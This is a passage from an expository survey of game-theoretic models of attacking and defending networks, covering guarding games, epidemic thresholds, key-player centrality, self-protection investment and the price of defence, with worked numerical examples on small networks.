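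This example refutes the first premise for networks whose value depends on connection, but it doesn't show how often the premise fails in practice. The abstract of Dziubiński and Goyal's *How to Defend a Network* (2014), an earlier version of the article, lists applications to the US airport network and the London Underground. Neither its 2015 text nor the published article reports results for them, so the evidence consists of proofs and small constructed examples.

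### The queen sacrifice

Dziubiński and Goyal use "queen sacrifice", the chess term for giving up the queen to gain a better position, to describe a defender who deliberately leaves a key node unprotected. The earlier five-node example suggests why this can make sense.

The main example is a clique plus one extra node linked only to a clique member, i. Suppose the clique has nine nodes, an attack costs 16 and a guard costs 3.55. Node i has the most links and is the only node whose removal splits the network.

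If nothing is guarded, the attacker removes i. This leaves a clique of eight and one isolated node, together worth 64 + 1 = 65. The attacker stops there, because removing another node from the clique would reduce the value by only 64 − 49 = 15, less than the cost of 16.

If the defender guards only i, the attacker can no longer split the network but can still shrink it. Removing one node from a connected network of ten lowers its value by 19, and removing another lowers it by 17, so the attacker removes two nodes. The defender's payoff is then 64 − 3.55 = 60.45. Guarding all ten nodes preserves the network's full value of 100 but costs 35.50, for a payoff of 64.50.

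Leaving i open is therefore the best choice, because losing i makes what is left too small to be worth attacking further. At this price, it beats guarding everything by only half a unit. That margin grows as guards become more expensive, and guarding everything is better only if a guard costs less than 3.50. Leaving i open beats guarding only i by 4.55, and it remains better at any price for guards, since guarding only i leaves less value even before the defender pays.

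The same example shows that extra links can hurt the defender. Adding the eight missing links makes the network a clique of ten, so the defender can no longer sacrifice part of it at little loss. An attacker would remove two nodes from the unguarded network and leave 64, so the defender does best by guarding everything, which yields 64.50.

The effect is larger in a second example, a network of 12 nodes in which an attack costs 30 and a guard costs 50. The defender's best plan is to guard a node c and let the attacker take a node d. This leaves pieces of ten and one, worth 101, for a payoff of 51. If a link is added between two nodes, e and f, removing d no longer splits the network, but removing d and e together leaves pieces of nine and one. A defender who still guards only c ends up with 82 − 50 = 32. The best plan is now to guard both d and e, which deters the attacker and gives a payoff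 of 144 − 100 = 44, 7 less than before the link was added. If the defender adds links until the network is complete, removing any node destroys only 23, so nobody attacks and the defender keeps the full 144.

Windmill graphs keep down total spending on attack and defence because the defender can sacrifice one critical node. This node is linked to every other node, and the others form separate cliques of equal size, except that one clique may be smaller. Suppose there are 13 nodes in three cliques of four around the critical node, an attack costs 8 and a guard costs 11. The defender guards nothing, the attacker removes the critical node, and the remaining cliques are too small to be worth attacking. The defender's payoff is 48, and total spending is 8. In a complete network of 13 nodes at the same prices, the defender guards every node, spends 143 and gets a payoff of 26.

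The most central node of a windmill is therefore the attacker's target and the worst place for a lone guard, because a guard there would only preserve a large connected piece for the attacker to reduce. In Dziubiński and Goyal's 2013 model, by contrast, the defender also chose the network, and the best design was a star with a guarded hub. *Optimal design and defense of networks under link attacks* (Bravard, Charroin and Touati, 2016) adapts that model to attacks on links. The designer builds protected and unprotected links, and the attacker pays to remove up to a fixed number of the unprotected ones.

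### When each node pays for its own guard

Airports often choose their own security checks, so there may be no single defender. Dziubiński and Goyal also study a game in which each node decides whether to guard itself. A node that survives in a piece of x nodes receives an equal share of the piece's value, f(x)/x, minus the cost of its guard if it bought one. A node that the attacker removes gets nothing.

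In the four-node star, suppose an attack costs 10 and a guard costs 5. A single defender would guard the hub and end up with 16 − 5 = 11. If each node decides for itself, the hub doesn't buy the guard, because it would pay the full 5 to secure a share of 16/4 = 4, even though the guard would also benefit the leaves. The attacker then removes the hub, and the three leaves together keep 3.

Networks with several important nodes also have a coordination problem. For example, suppose two linked hubs have four leaves each, an attack costs 20 and a guard costs 7. If both hubs buy guards, nobody attacks and each hub makes 10 − 7 = 3. If only one does, the attacker removes the other, and the guarded hub is left in a piece of five nodes with a share of 5, less than the 7 it paid. It is therefore an equilibrium for both hubs to buy guards, with a total payoff of 86, and also for neither to buy one,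 with a total payoff of 8.

Nodes can also buy more guards than the network needs. In one network of 11 nodes, five two-node separators are worth attacking, and all five share one node, so a single guard there would block them all. If the other node in each separator buys a guard instead, the shared node has no reason to buy one and none of the five can safely drop theirs, so the network ends up with five guards when one would be enough.

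### Hidden guards and imperfect guards

Dziubiński and Goyal regard the order of moves as mainly a convenience. They argue that if both sides move at the same time, the attacker still uses only worthwhile essential separators and the defender still uses economical transversals, at least when attacks are expensive. When one guard can block every worthwhile separator, they say, neither side randomises and the outcome is the same as when the sides move in turn.

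This last claim ignores the cost of the guard. In the four-node star with an attack cost of 10, the sequential game ends with the defender guarding the hub and the attacker not attacking. If the attacker cannot see the guard, this outcome is no longer stable. A defender who is sure that no attack will come does better to drop the guard and save its cost of 3.5, but the attacker would then remove the hub. The only equilibrium is mixed. The defender guards the hub with probability 3/13, which makes the attacker's expected gain, 13 × 10/13, equal to the cost of an attack. The attacker attacks the hub 27 percent of the time, which makes the expected loss that a guard prevents equal to the guard's cost. The defender's expected payoff is still 12.5, but the hub now falls about one time in five. The theory still identifies the right node, but a guard deters attacks completely only if the attacker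 can see it.

Kovenock and Roberson model a contest over connectivity in which the attacker cannot see the defence. On a tree, the attacker needs to win only one node. In other networks, the attacker may have to win every node in a minimal cut set, which is a separator that contains no smaller separator. The defender keeps the network connected by winning at least one node in each of these sets.

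When the minimal cut sets don't overlap, the attacker strikes at most one of them, and the probability of choosing a set is inversely proportional to its size. The five-node network has two minimal cut sets, {b} and {c, d}, so an attack targets b with probability 2/3 and c and d together with probability 1/3. If the defender fights, it puts force on b and on either c or d, chosen at random. Neither side ever puts force on a or e. In Riehl and Cao's game on the same network, a was the attacker's most frequent target. Here, losing a doesn't disconnect the other nodes, so it doesn't hurt the defender.

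Whether the attacker strikes at all depends on the ratio

α = D / (A · S)

where D and A are the values that the defender and attacker place on winning, and S is the sum of 1/(size of the set) over all the minimal cut sets. For the five-node network, S is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the defender values the network three times as highly as the attacker values disrupting it, α is 2 and the attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α, or half the time. If they value it equally, α is 2/3. The attacker then always strikes and the defender abandons the network one time in three. Giving b a twin with the same links would turn {b} into a set of two, lower S to 1 and raise α to 1, at which point the defender never abandons the network.

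This contest is limited as a test of centrality because it counts every disconnection the same. In a ring of eight nodes, removing any two nodes that aren't neighbours disconnects the rest. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct for rings, the attacker strikes two nodes with one node between them, leaving pieces of one and five nodes, worth 26 under f(x) = x². An attacker in Dziubiński and Goyal's game would strike two opposite nodes, leaving two pieces of three nodes, worth 18. All the nodes of a ring have the same centrality, so ranking single nodes by centrality can't distinguish these pairs.

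Dziubiński and Goyal consider perfect defence a more serious assumption than the order of moves. Under the Tullock formula, putting more force on a node raises the chance of holding it but does not guarantee it, so the best defence can cover several nodes of the same separator. They show this for two hubs that share the same neighbours. Guarding one hub is enough if guards are perfect, but if they are imperfect, a defender with a fixed amount of force should split it evenly between the hubs. For example, if a guard lets 40 percent of attacks through and the attacker strikes both hubs, the network splits 40 percent of the time with one hub guarded and 16 percent of the time with both guarded. Top-k guarding, which covers both hubs, looks less wasteful in this case.

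An imperfect guard may deter as well as a perfect one. In the four-node star, a guard that lets 40 percent of attacks through reduces the expected damage from an attack on the hub from 13 to 5.2. If an attack costs between 7 and 13, neither the hub nor a leaf is worth attacking, just as with a perfect guard. The guard's imperfection matters only when attacks cost little or deterrence has failed.

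The paper also acknowledges that a piece's value depends only on its size. A piece with a hospital is worth no more than one of the same size without, and a ring is worth as much as a clique of the same size. This makes the loss from a split easy to calculate, but it excludes the kind of damage closeness describes, where all nodes stay connected but the routes between them get longer.

### How hard it is to find the right nodes

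Centrality rankings are appealing largely because they are quick to compute. *Modelling Network Resilience* (Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to compute the exact answer in a related game, called a graph division game. A network operator places k controllers on nodes, and an attacker removes ℓ nodes. A node survives if the attacker doesn't remove it and it can still reach a surviving controller. Unlike a guard, a controller doesn't protect the node it is on. The operator's score is the number of surviving nodes.

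Suppose the operator of the five-node network places two controllers and the attacker, who sees them, removes one node. If one controller is on a and the other is on c, d or e, four nodes survive whichever node the attacker removes, which is the best possible result. With any other placement, the attacker can leave three or fewer. For example, removing b cuts off a, which then needs its own controller. The best placements all include a, which ranks lowest on every measure, and exclude b, which ranks highest.

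The difficulty depends on who has to find what:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best placement of controllers after a known attack | easy, in time proportional to the size of the network |
| Best attack on known controllers | NP-complete |
| Best attack when the operator replies | NP-complete |
| Best placement when the attacker replies | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

After an attack, the operator only has to put the controllers in the largest remaining pieces. Redundancy makes the attacker's problem harder. Gutowski and colleagues prove this by building a network in which all the main nodes have controllers and link to each other, and some pairs of them also share a small extra node. An extra node fails only if both of its main nodes do. An attacker with t attacks does the most damage by hitting t main nodes in which every pair shares an extra node, and finding them means finding a clique of size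 t, a standard hard problem. Scores for single nodes are little help, since an extra node survives the loss of either one of its main nodes alone.

Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, the result is good enough?" Computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. The operator moves first, and even checking that a proposed placement works requires solving the attacker's problem, which is itself hard.

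These are worst-case results, and some types of network are easier. The best attack can be found in polynomial time on interval graphs, where each node represents a stretch of a line and two nodes are linked if their stretches overlap. Finding it is also manageable on networks with low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, where the running time grows as 3 to the power of the treewidth. Gutowski and colleagues conjecture that the operator's problem is also easy on both types.

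It is still unknown how hard the game is to solve when both sides hide and randomise their choices. A common method starts with a few strategies for each side and repeatedly adds each side's best reply to the opponent's current mix, but finding these replies is NP-complete for both sides. An optimal plan can also require a very large number of strategies. In a complete network of 20 nodes with ten controllers and ten attacks, ten nodes survive unless the attacker hits exactly the ten with controllers, in which case none do. The optimal plan for each side randomises over all 184,756 sets of ten nodes.

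A nearly optimal plan is much simpler in that example. An operator who picks at random from just 100 different sets loses all the controllers at most one time in 100, an average loss of at most 0.1 of a node.

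## Attacks that spread from node to node

In the models of the last section, an attack destroys only the nodes it hits and the routes through them. A computer virus, a rumour or extremist recruitment can also spread from each captured node to its neighbours, so the loss from a node depends on how far the damage travels. The first premise, that a node's score measures the loss if it falls, is therefore more likely to be true, because eigenvector and Katz–Bonacich centrality both count long chains of links.

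### Epidemics and the largest eigenvalue

Suppose each infected node infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate μ, after which it can catch the infection again. Early in an outbreak, the small probability p(i) that node i is infected changes at the rate

β · (sum of p(j) over all neighbours j of i) − μ · p(i)

Eigenvector centrality uses the same sum over neighbours. If the probabilities are proportional to the eigenvector scores, the sum equals λ · p(i), where λ is again the network's largest eigenvalue, and every probability grows at the rate βλ − μ. Other patterns grow more slowly, so this one comes to dominate. The outbreak therefore dies out if

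β/μ < 1/λ

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) attributes this threshold to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, and stresses that the threshold depends on no other detail of the network.

A defender who can vaccinate one node should choose the one whose removal lowers λ the most. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2008), in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, define a node's dynamical importance as the fraction by which λ falls when the node is removed. When links run both ways, a short argument gives their estimate of it. Scale the eigenvector scores x(i) so that their squares add up to 1. Then λ equals twice the sum of x(i) · x(j) over all links. Removing node k deletes the terms for its links, which add up to 2λ · x(k)², and leaves scores whose squares add up to 1 − x(k)². Dividing what is left of λ by this new total shows that the fall is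 at most

x(k)² / (1 − x(k)²)

as a fraction of λ. If x(k)² is small and the other nodes' scores barely change, the fall is close to x(k)² itself. So the relevant score is the square of eigenvector centrality, as *Immunization of networks with community structure* (2009) also notes. When links run one way, the estimate uses the product of two scores, one for the links into the node and one for the links out of it.

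The estimate works well even on the tiny five-node network with a square:

| Node removed | Square of its eigenvector score | Actual fall in λ | New threshold for β/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 31% | 34% | 0.71 |
| c or d | 22% | 24% | 0.62 |
| e | 19% | 19% | 0.58 |
| a | 7% | 6% | 0.50 |

The threshold for the intact network is 0.47. If β/μ is 0.6, removing b, c or d stops the outbreak, but removing a or e does not. If β/μ is 0.48, removing any node stops it, so the ranking doesn't matter.

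The estimate is too low on a star. The hub has half the total of the squares, so the estimated fall in λ is 50 percent, but removing the hub leaves no links and λ drops to zero. On the two-clique network with the go-between x, the estimate ranks the nodes wrongly. The estimated fall is 11 percent for removing a neighbour of x and 3 percent for removing x, but the actual falls are 1.3 percent and 2.6 percent, so the node with the lowest eigenvector score is the best one to remove. Removing a member of one clique leaves the other clique intact, and the infection can persist there. Restrepo and colleagues observe that λ is often well separated from the second-largest eigenvalue, but here the two are 4.11 and 4.00. A defender who knows that the outbreak is confined to one clique should still remove a member of that clique, which lowers that clique's eigenvalue from 4 to 3.

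The estimate did better on the large real networks Restrepo and colleagues tested, which were protein interactions in yeast (2,361 nodes), a map of the Internet (21,885) and emails at Kiel University (64,385). It was slightly too high for the most important nodes but did not change the ranking. One email account was so dominant that they had to calculate its importance directly. In the email network, many accounts with only a few contacts were far more important than some of the best connected ones. Removing nodes by dynamical importance, recalculated after each removal, lowered λ much faster than removing them by recalculated degree.

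*Network connectivity under a probabilistic node failure model* (2020) reports that finding the best k nodes to remove is NP-hard, so researchers rely on approximations. In *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread*, Saha, Adiga and colleagues (2015) use the fact that the number of long walks that return to their starting point grows roughly as the spectral radius λ raised to the length of the walk. Their algorithm removes the nodes or links that lie on the most of these walks relative to their cost. It guarantees a total cost within a factor of about (log n)² of the minimum, and it outperformed all earlier heuristics in their tests.

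### The most active player and the key player

Katz–Bonacich centrality suits a milder kind of contagion, in which one person's activity encourages their neighbours'. In a simplified version of the game of Ballester and colleagues, player i chooses an effort e(i) and receives

e(i) − e(i)²/2 + δ · e(i) · (sum of the neighbours' efforts)

A player's best effort is 1 + δ · (sum of the neighbours' efforts). Repeatedly substituting the neighbours' best efforts into this expression gives the equilibrium effort b(i) = 1 + K(i), where the 1 counts the walk of length zero. As in an epidemic, δ must stay below 1/λ. In the full game all players also compete with one another, which lowers everyone's effort but does not change whose removal lowers the total most.

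Removing player i eliminates every walk that visits i. To count these walks, let m(j, i) be the discounted number of walks from j to i. Each such walk consists of a first arrival at i, followed by a walk from i back to i, so the first arrivals alone number m(j, i)/m(i, i). A walk from j to k that visits i is a first arrival at i followed by any walk from i to k, which gives

m(j, i) · m(i, k) / m(i, i)

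Adding this up over all starting points j and endpoints k gives player i's intercentrality, the score described earlier for choosing whom to remove:

c(i) = b(i)² / m(i, i)

The player with the highest intercentrality is the key player. Squaring b(i) counts walks into i as well as walks out of it. Dividing by m(i, i) prevents walks that visit i several times from counting more than once.

Ballester and colleagues give an example in which the most active player and the key player can differ. Player 1 bridges two fully connected groups of five, with links to two members of each group. These four members are of type 2, and the other six are of type 3.

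| Player | Links | b, δ = 0.1 | Intercentrality, δ = 0.1 | b, δ = 0.2 | Intercentrality, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | **41.67** |
| Type 2 | 5 | **1.88** | **3.28** | **9.17** | 40.33 |
| Type 3 | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Type 2 players are always the most active. With δ = 0.1, each is also a key player, because long walks add little. With δ = 0.2, total effort is 91.7. Removing player 1 separates the groups and lowers the effort of each of the remaining ten players to 5, for a total of 50. Removing a type 2 player leaves 51.3, so player 1 is now the key player. More of a type 2 player's walks return to that player within the group, so m(i, i) is 2.08, compared with 1.67 for player 1.

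A bridge node is not necessarily the key player. In the earlier two-clique network, x has only one link into each group. Again with δ = 0.2, removing x lowers total effort by 10.4, while removing one of its neighbours lowers it by 21.1. In the epidemic model on the same network, removing x lowered λ more than removing a neighbour did. Both calculations count the same walks, but the first measures the loss of total activity and the second measures the change in the point at which an outbreak can sustain itself.

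### When a guarded star is the best design

*Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a defender who designs a network and places defences on it, and an attacker who then chooses which nodes to attack and how the successful forces move on from there. In many circumstances, the best design is a star with all the defence on the hub. Networks with several hubs or several separate pieces can be better, depending on how conflict works, how value grows with size and how many resources each side has.

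*Robust Networks*, apparently an earlier version of this work, explains the advantage of the star with a simpler rule for how attacks spread. The Tullock formula decides the contest at each node. A captured node brings down every neighbour that has less than one unit of defence, and the attack continues outwards in the same way. A surviving piece of m nodes out of n is worth (m/n)², so the intact network is worth 1.

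Suppose each side has four units. In a star with all four defending the hub, an attacker who puts everything on the hub wins half the time and destroys the whole network, so the expected value is 0.5. Suppose instead that the defender builds two linked hubs, each with half the leaves, and puts two units on each. The attacker also puts two units on each. Each half of the network then survives with probability 1/2, independently of the other. On average half the nodes survive, as in the star, but the expected value is only

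1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.375

Because value grows faster than size, the defender prefers an even chance of keeping everything to a likelier outcome of keeping half.

This argument requires budgets that are small relative to the number of nodes. In a star of 12 nodes, the attacker does better by taking four undefended leaves for certain than by attacking the hub, which leaves 8 nodes worth 0.44. With these budgets, the hub becomes the best target only when there are at least 16 nodes. If both budgets are large, *Robust Networks* finds that dense networks with spread-out defences work better. A defender with no defence budget should build separate pieces of equal size. Against four units of attack, it is best to build eight pieces, of which four survive.

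The guarded star is the clearest case for targeting the most central node, because the attacker and defender both concentrate all their resources on it. But the defender designs that network around a hub, so the result offers little guidance for existing networks.

### Nodes that buy their own protection

In many networks, each computer or firm pays for its own protection. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar's *Network security and contagion* (2016) studies a game in which each agent i buys a probability q(i) of being immune. An infection starts at a random agent and passes along every link, stopping only at immune agents. Being infected costs the agent 1, and the cost of protection rises ever more steeply with q(i), for example as C · q(i)²/2.

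Agent i's chance of infection is (1 − q(i))R(i), where R(i) is the chance that the infection reaches i. Since R(i) does not depend on q(i), the agent's best choice is q(i) = R(i)/C. Agents who are well shielded by others therefore buy less protection.

Acemoglu and colleagues solve the case where protection is expensive, so that everyone buys only a little. The infection then almost always gets through if there are two separate routes, because both would have to be blocked. Only gatekeepers matter, meaning nodes that lie on every path between two others. Let g(i, j) be the fraction of all nodes whose infection can reach i only through j, counting j itself. From this they derive two centrality measures:

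- protection centrality of i: the sum of g(i, j) over all other nodes j, which measures how well others shield i
- gatekeeping centrality of i: 1 plus the sum of g(j, i) over all other nodes j, which measures how well i shields the others

| Node | Protection centrality | Gatekeeping centrality |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| c, d, e | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| a | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In equilibrium, each agent in the five-node network invests about (1/C) · (1 − protection centrality/C). All five therefore invest close to 1/C, with node b investing slightly more and node a slightly less. The investments best for the whole network are roughly proportional to gatekeeping centrality, at 3.0/C for b and 1.8/C for each of the others. Every agent underinvests, and b underinvests the most because it ignores the benefit to the nodes it shields.

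On a tree, ranking nodes by exposure, from lowest protection centrality to highest, gives the same order as closeness. Ranking them by gatekeeping centrality gives the same order as betweenness. So the nodes that buy the most protection may not be the ones that should. In networks with loops, gatekeeping centrality, unlike betweenness, does not count routes that other routes can replace. In the five-node network, c and d have higher betweenness than a and e, but all four have the same gatekeeping centrality.

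These approximations are derived for small investments, but Acemoglu and colleagues found them close to the exact equilibrium on stars, rings and pairs of linked groups even when protection was cheaper. In a further extension, each link transmits the infection only some of the time. Two separate routes to a node then make infection more likely than one, and nodes in denser networks buy more protection.

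### An attacker who chooses where the infection starts

The second part of *Network security and contagion* considers an attacker who sees every node's protection and chooses where to strike, rather than an attack that starts at a random node. Because infection can travel along a path in either direction, the expected number of infections from attacking node i is n times the probability that a random attack would infect i, where n is the number of nodes. The best target is therefore the node that a random attack is most likely to infect.

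Suppose C is 10 and the agents in the five-node network have bought protection against random attacks, with q about 0.09 each. An attack on b infects 84 percent of the network on average, compared with 83 percent for c, d or e and 80 percent for a. Every centrality measure correctly ranks b as the best target, but the attacker gains almost nothing by knowing this, because the starting point hardly matters when infection passes easily.

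Agents who expect a deliberate attack have an additional reason to buy protection, because it diverts the attacker to someone else. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two linked agents who each buy a 66 percent chance of immunity when 63 percent would be best for both. If the attack were random, the same pair would buy too little. In the model, the attacker faces a penalty that rises steeply as the attack becomes more concentrated on one agent. In networks where all agents are in equivalent positions, they overinvest if this penalty is small and underinvest if it is large. Without the penalty, there might be no equilibrium in fixed choices, since each agent would want to be slightly better protected than the next.

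A threat of deliberate attack can also make some agents buy less protection. Suppose removing a node from a tree leaves several branches. An infection that starts in a small branch has to pass through this node to reach most of the network, so protecting the node makes small branches less attractive to attack and shifts the attack to larger ones. If the larger branches are farther away, the node benefits because more nodes stand between it and the attack. If they are closer, the node is better off buying less protection than it would against a random attack. The node's betweenness alone does not determine whether it should buy less.

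### Networks that form under threat of attack

In a 2016 game by Goyal, Jabbari, Kearns and colleagues, each agent can buy links as well as immunity, and then an attacker picks one node. If that node isn't immune, the attack destroys it and every node connected to it by a path of nodes that aren't immune. Each survivor's payoff is the number of nodes it can still reach minus what it spent, and social welfare is the sum of these payoffs.

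The game has three types of attacker. One strikes at random, one destroys as many nodes as possible, and one does the most damage to welfare. The last two can choose very different targets. In a 25-node example, the second type would destroy a group of seven, leaving pieces of 11 and 7 nodes. The third type would destroy a single node, because its loss breaks the network into pieces of 7, 2, 8 and 7. The sum of the squares of the piece sizes, the measure of value from the last section, is 170 after the attack on the group and 166 after the attack on the single node.

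An agent in the piece of size 2 can prevent this by buying one more link. The attacker then does more damage by attacking a group of seven nodes, which includes the node at the other end of the new link. The agent buys the link knowing that this node will be destroyed, because the purchase redirects the attack and leaves the agent connected to 11 nodes instead of 2.

The 2016 paper showed that, for the first two types of attacker, welfare in equilibrium is at least n² minus a term that grows as n^(5/3). *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) tightened that term to one proportional to n and proved the same bound for the third type, which the earlier paper had left open. With 1,000 nodes, n² is a million, and the two terms are 100,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A loss proportional to n also occurs when there is no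 attacker, so the threat of attack reduces these agents' welfare very little. The result covers only equilibria in which someone buys a link and someone buys immunity. If links cost more than 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody buys any links.

Doubez and colleagues also constructed an attacker who does far more harm than the one who tries to minimise welfare. With this attacker, equilibrium welfare can be as low as in a network with no links. An attacker who always does the most damage to the finished network is predictable, and agents build with that in mind. The harm comes from the way a rule for choosing targets changes what agents build, and no ranking of the finished network's nodes can measure that effect.

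### An attacker who steers the spread

In the epidemic models, the attacker at most chooses where the infection starts, and chance determines how it spreads. In the game of Waniek and colleagues, the attacker chooses each new node, as a recruiter chooses each new contact, and captures nodes one after another until a time limit. The payoff is the number of nodes captured. The time needed to capture a node is its degree plus its security, divided by the number of its neighbours that the attacker already holds. This sum is not divided for the first node, and every later node needs at least one captured neighbour.

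In the five-node network with no security and a time limit of just under 8, an attacker who starts at a and moves to b, the top-ranked node, holds both after 4 units of time, captures c at 6, and runs out of time with three nodes. The attacker can capture four by leaving b until last. After capturing e at 2, c at 4 and d at 6, the attacker holds two of b's three neighbours, so b takes 3/2 units instead of 3 and falls at 7.5.

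Finding the best order is NP-complete in general. Waniek and colleagues prove this using a standard hard problem, which asks whether a limited number of three-element sets can cover a whole collection of elements. Their network has a slow-to-capture node for each set, from which the attacker can reach that set's elements. Each element leads to a large bundle of nodes that can be captured quickly. To capture enough nodes in time, the attacker needs every bundle but has time to capture only the allowed number of set nodes. An attacker who could always find the best order could therefore solve the covering problem. This difficulty carries over to the defender, as it does to the operator in the graph division game.

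Some networks are easier to analyse. In a clique, the defender should spread security evenly. In a tree, every node after the first has exactly one captured neighbour when it is captured, so its capture time is fixed and the attacker can find the best plan quickly. In a star, the best defence depends on how much time the attacker has. Suppose the defender of a five-node star has 8 units of security. If the attacker has less than 3 units of time, the defender should put 2 units on each leaf and none on the hub, which prevents any capture. If the attacker has longer, the first capture is unavoidable and the defender should put all 8 units on the hub. The attacker then captures a leaf after 1 unit of time and needs another 12 to capture the hub. The defender should therefore guard the hub, the most central node, only in the second case.

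### Centrality-based defences in simulations

For other networks, Waniek and colleagues compared rules of thumb by simulation. The defender could spread security evenly, at random, or so that as many nodes as possible took equally long to capture. The defender could also use centrality, giving each node security in proportion to its score (a "high" rule) or to the inverse of its score (a "low" rule). The scores were degree, closeness, betweenness and versions of these based on the Shapley value. The attacker could take the available node that was quickest to capture, take the one with the most captured neighbours, or mix the two. There were 10 units of security and one unit of time per node. They averaged each result over 100 artificial networks.

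In networks of 80 nodes, guarding low-betweenness nodes always worked better than guarding high-betweenness ones. Members of dense groups have low betweenness because their neighbours are linked directly to each other. An attacker who can start anywhere doesn't need a bridge to reach such a group, and each capture inside it makes the next one quicker.

In the two-clique network with the same settings, the defender has 110 units of security and the attacker has 11 units of time. If the defender allocates security by betweenness, x and its two neighbours get all of it, and the other eight clique nodes get none. The attacker then captures three of these eight, at times 4, 8 and 10. If the defender spreads the security evenly, the quickest capture takes 12 units of time, so the attacker captures nothing.

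Spreading security evenly across nodes was also one of the better rules in the simulations. It did better than equalising capture times because it leaves hubs harder to capture than other nodes, which discourages the attacker from taking them. Earlier work had found equal security best when contagion was random.

The best rule for the defender depended on the type of network and on its size:

| Type of network | 80 nodes, attacker plays the best order | 1,000 nodes, attacker uses the best rule of thumb |
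|---|---|---|
| Random | Low closeness, low betweenness | High closeness, high degree and high Shapley versions of both, nearly tied |
| Scale-free | High Shapley degree, high Shapley closeness | Low Shapley degree |
| Preferential attachment | High Shapley degree, low Shapley closeness | High degree |
| Small-world | Low closeness, low degree | Low Shapley closeness |
| Random tree | High Shapley degree | High degree |

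In preferential attachment networks, where new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, hubs have far more links at 1,000 nodes than at 80. Waniek and colleagues think this is why guarding by degree becomes so effective there.

They conclude that centrality-based defence is often effective, especially with Shapley-based measures, but the table supports a weaker claim. For random and scale-free networks, the best rule at one size is close to the opposite of the best rule at the other. The high and low versions of Shapley closeness also both rank among the best rules, which is suspicious because they guard opposite nodes. This is probably because the measure counts the nodes within three links, which in a small, dense network is nearly all of them. Every node then gets almost the same score, and both rules spread security almost evenly.

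On networks of 1,000 nodes, allocating security by betweenness produced both the best and the worst results of any defence, depending on the attacker. It worked well against an attacker who targeted nodes with many captured neighbours, regardless of how long they took to capture, but badly against one who captured the quickest node available and so avoided the guarded ones. On four real social networks of 34 to 786 people, it was among the worst defences.

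The results also depend on the formula for capture times. When Waniek and colleagues raised capture times to the power 1.25, which makes slow captures slower still, equalising the times became one of the best defences. The small-world networks, previously the easiest to attack, became more resilient.

In a final experiment, the two sides played repeatedly on the same network. After each round, the defender moved security towards the nodes that had just been captured, and the attacker chose the best attack against the new defence. This improved defences that had started badly but made the best ones worse, because the defender took the extra security from nodes that the attacker then captured instead. After enough rounds, most of the initial defences performed about equally well.

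## Attackers who must avoid capture on the way

The third premise is that every node is equally easy to attack. It already failed in the last section, where hubs took longer to capture. Central nodes can also be hard targets because defenders are often there anyway. A guard who checks the wings of a building crosses the lobby between them, and a firewall on any of a server's links also protects the server.

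### A defender who covers one link

*The Price of Defense* (Mavronicolas, Michael and colleagues, 2020) studies a game with any number of attackers and one defender. Each attacker picks a node. The defender, which represents a firewall, picks a link and catches every attacker at either end. An attacker gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and the defender wants to catch as many attackers as possible. All nodes are worth the same, so a node's position matters only because it affects the risk of capture.

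In a star with m leaves, every link touches the hub, so an attacker there is always caught. The attackers therefore spread over the leaves, and the defender picks each link with probability 1/m. An attacker on a leaf escapes with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 75 percent with four leaves.

The attackers don't have to randomise individually. Four attackers who each sit on a different leaf of a four-leaf star are also in equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium requires only two things:

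- The attackers use only nodes that the defender covers with the lowest probability.
- The defender uses only links with the highest expected number of attackers at their ends.

In the five-node network, where a is linked only to b, and b, c, e and d form a square, the attackers choose a, c and d with probability 1/3 each. No two of these nodes are linked, so the defender can never catch attackers on two of them at once. The defender picks one of the links ab, bd and ce with equal probability. Together these links touch all five nodes, and a, c and d are each on only one of them, so each attacker's risk of capture is 1/3. The attackers never choose b or e, even though removing that pair did the most damage in the section on attacking several nodes.

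This is an example of a matching equilibrium. Each attacker chooses uniformly at random from a set of nodes with no links between them, and the defender chooses uniformly at random from a set of links that together touch every node. Each node in the attackers' set touches exactly one link in the defender's set. Mavronicolas and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the largest set of nodes with no links between them is as large as the smallest set of links that touches every node. All networks without loops of odd length meet this condition, including all trees.

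The attackers may avoid b even if it is worth much more than the other nodes. Suppose a single attacker's gain from a node is its betweenness score used earlier, which ranges from 0.40 for a to 0.75 for b. The attacker chooses node a 38 percent of the time and c and d 31 percent each, and never chooses b or e. Against a guard on a single node, the same attacker chose b 13 percent of the time. A defender who has to cover a, c and d also covers b often enough to deter an attack there.

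### The price of defence

The defence ratio is the number of attackers divided by the expected number the defender catches. The price of defence is the worst defence ratio over all Nash equilibria. A higher price of defence means the network is harder to defend.

The attackers go to the least covered nodes, so the ratio is 1 divided by the lowest probability with which the defender covers any node. Each link has two ends, so these probabilities add up to 2 across the network, and the lowest is at most 2/n. The price of defence is therefore at least n/2. For a star with m leaves it is m, almost twice the minimum of (m + 1)/2, because half of the defender's coverage goes to a hub that nobody attacks. In a matching equilibrium, the price of defence equals the number of nodes that the attackers use, so it is 3 for the five-node network, where the minimum is 2.5.

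A network reaches the minimum exactly when it has a fractional perfect matching, which gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights at every node add up to 1. In a ring, every link can get a weight of 1/2. The network of two five-node cliques joined by the go-between x also has a fractional perfect matching, so the defender can cover all eleven nodes equally and the attackers can choose among them equally. Attacking x is then as risky as attacking any other node.

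### Scanning a connected group

*Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues, 2019) extends the game to a defender who scans a connected group of s nodes. The link game is the case s = 2. The paper proves that every equilibrium on a given network has the same defence ratio and that the attackers gain nothing by coordinating.

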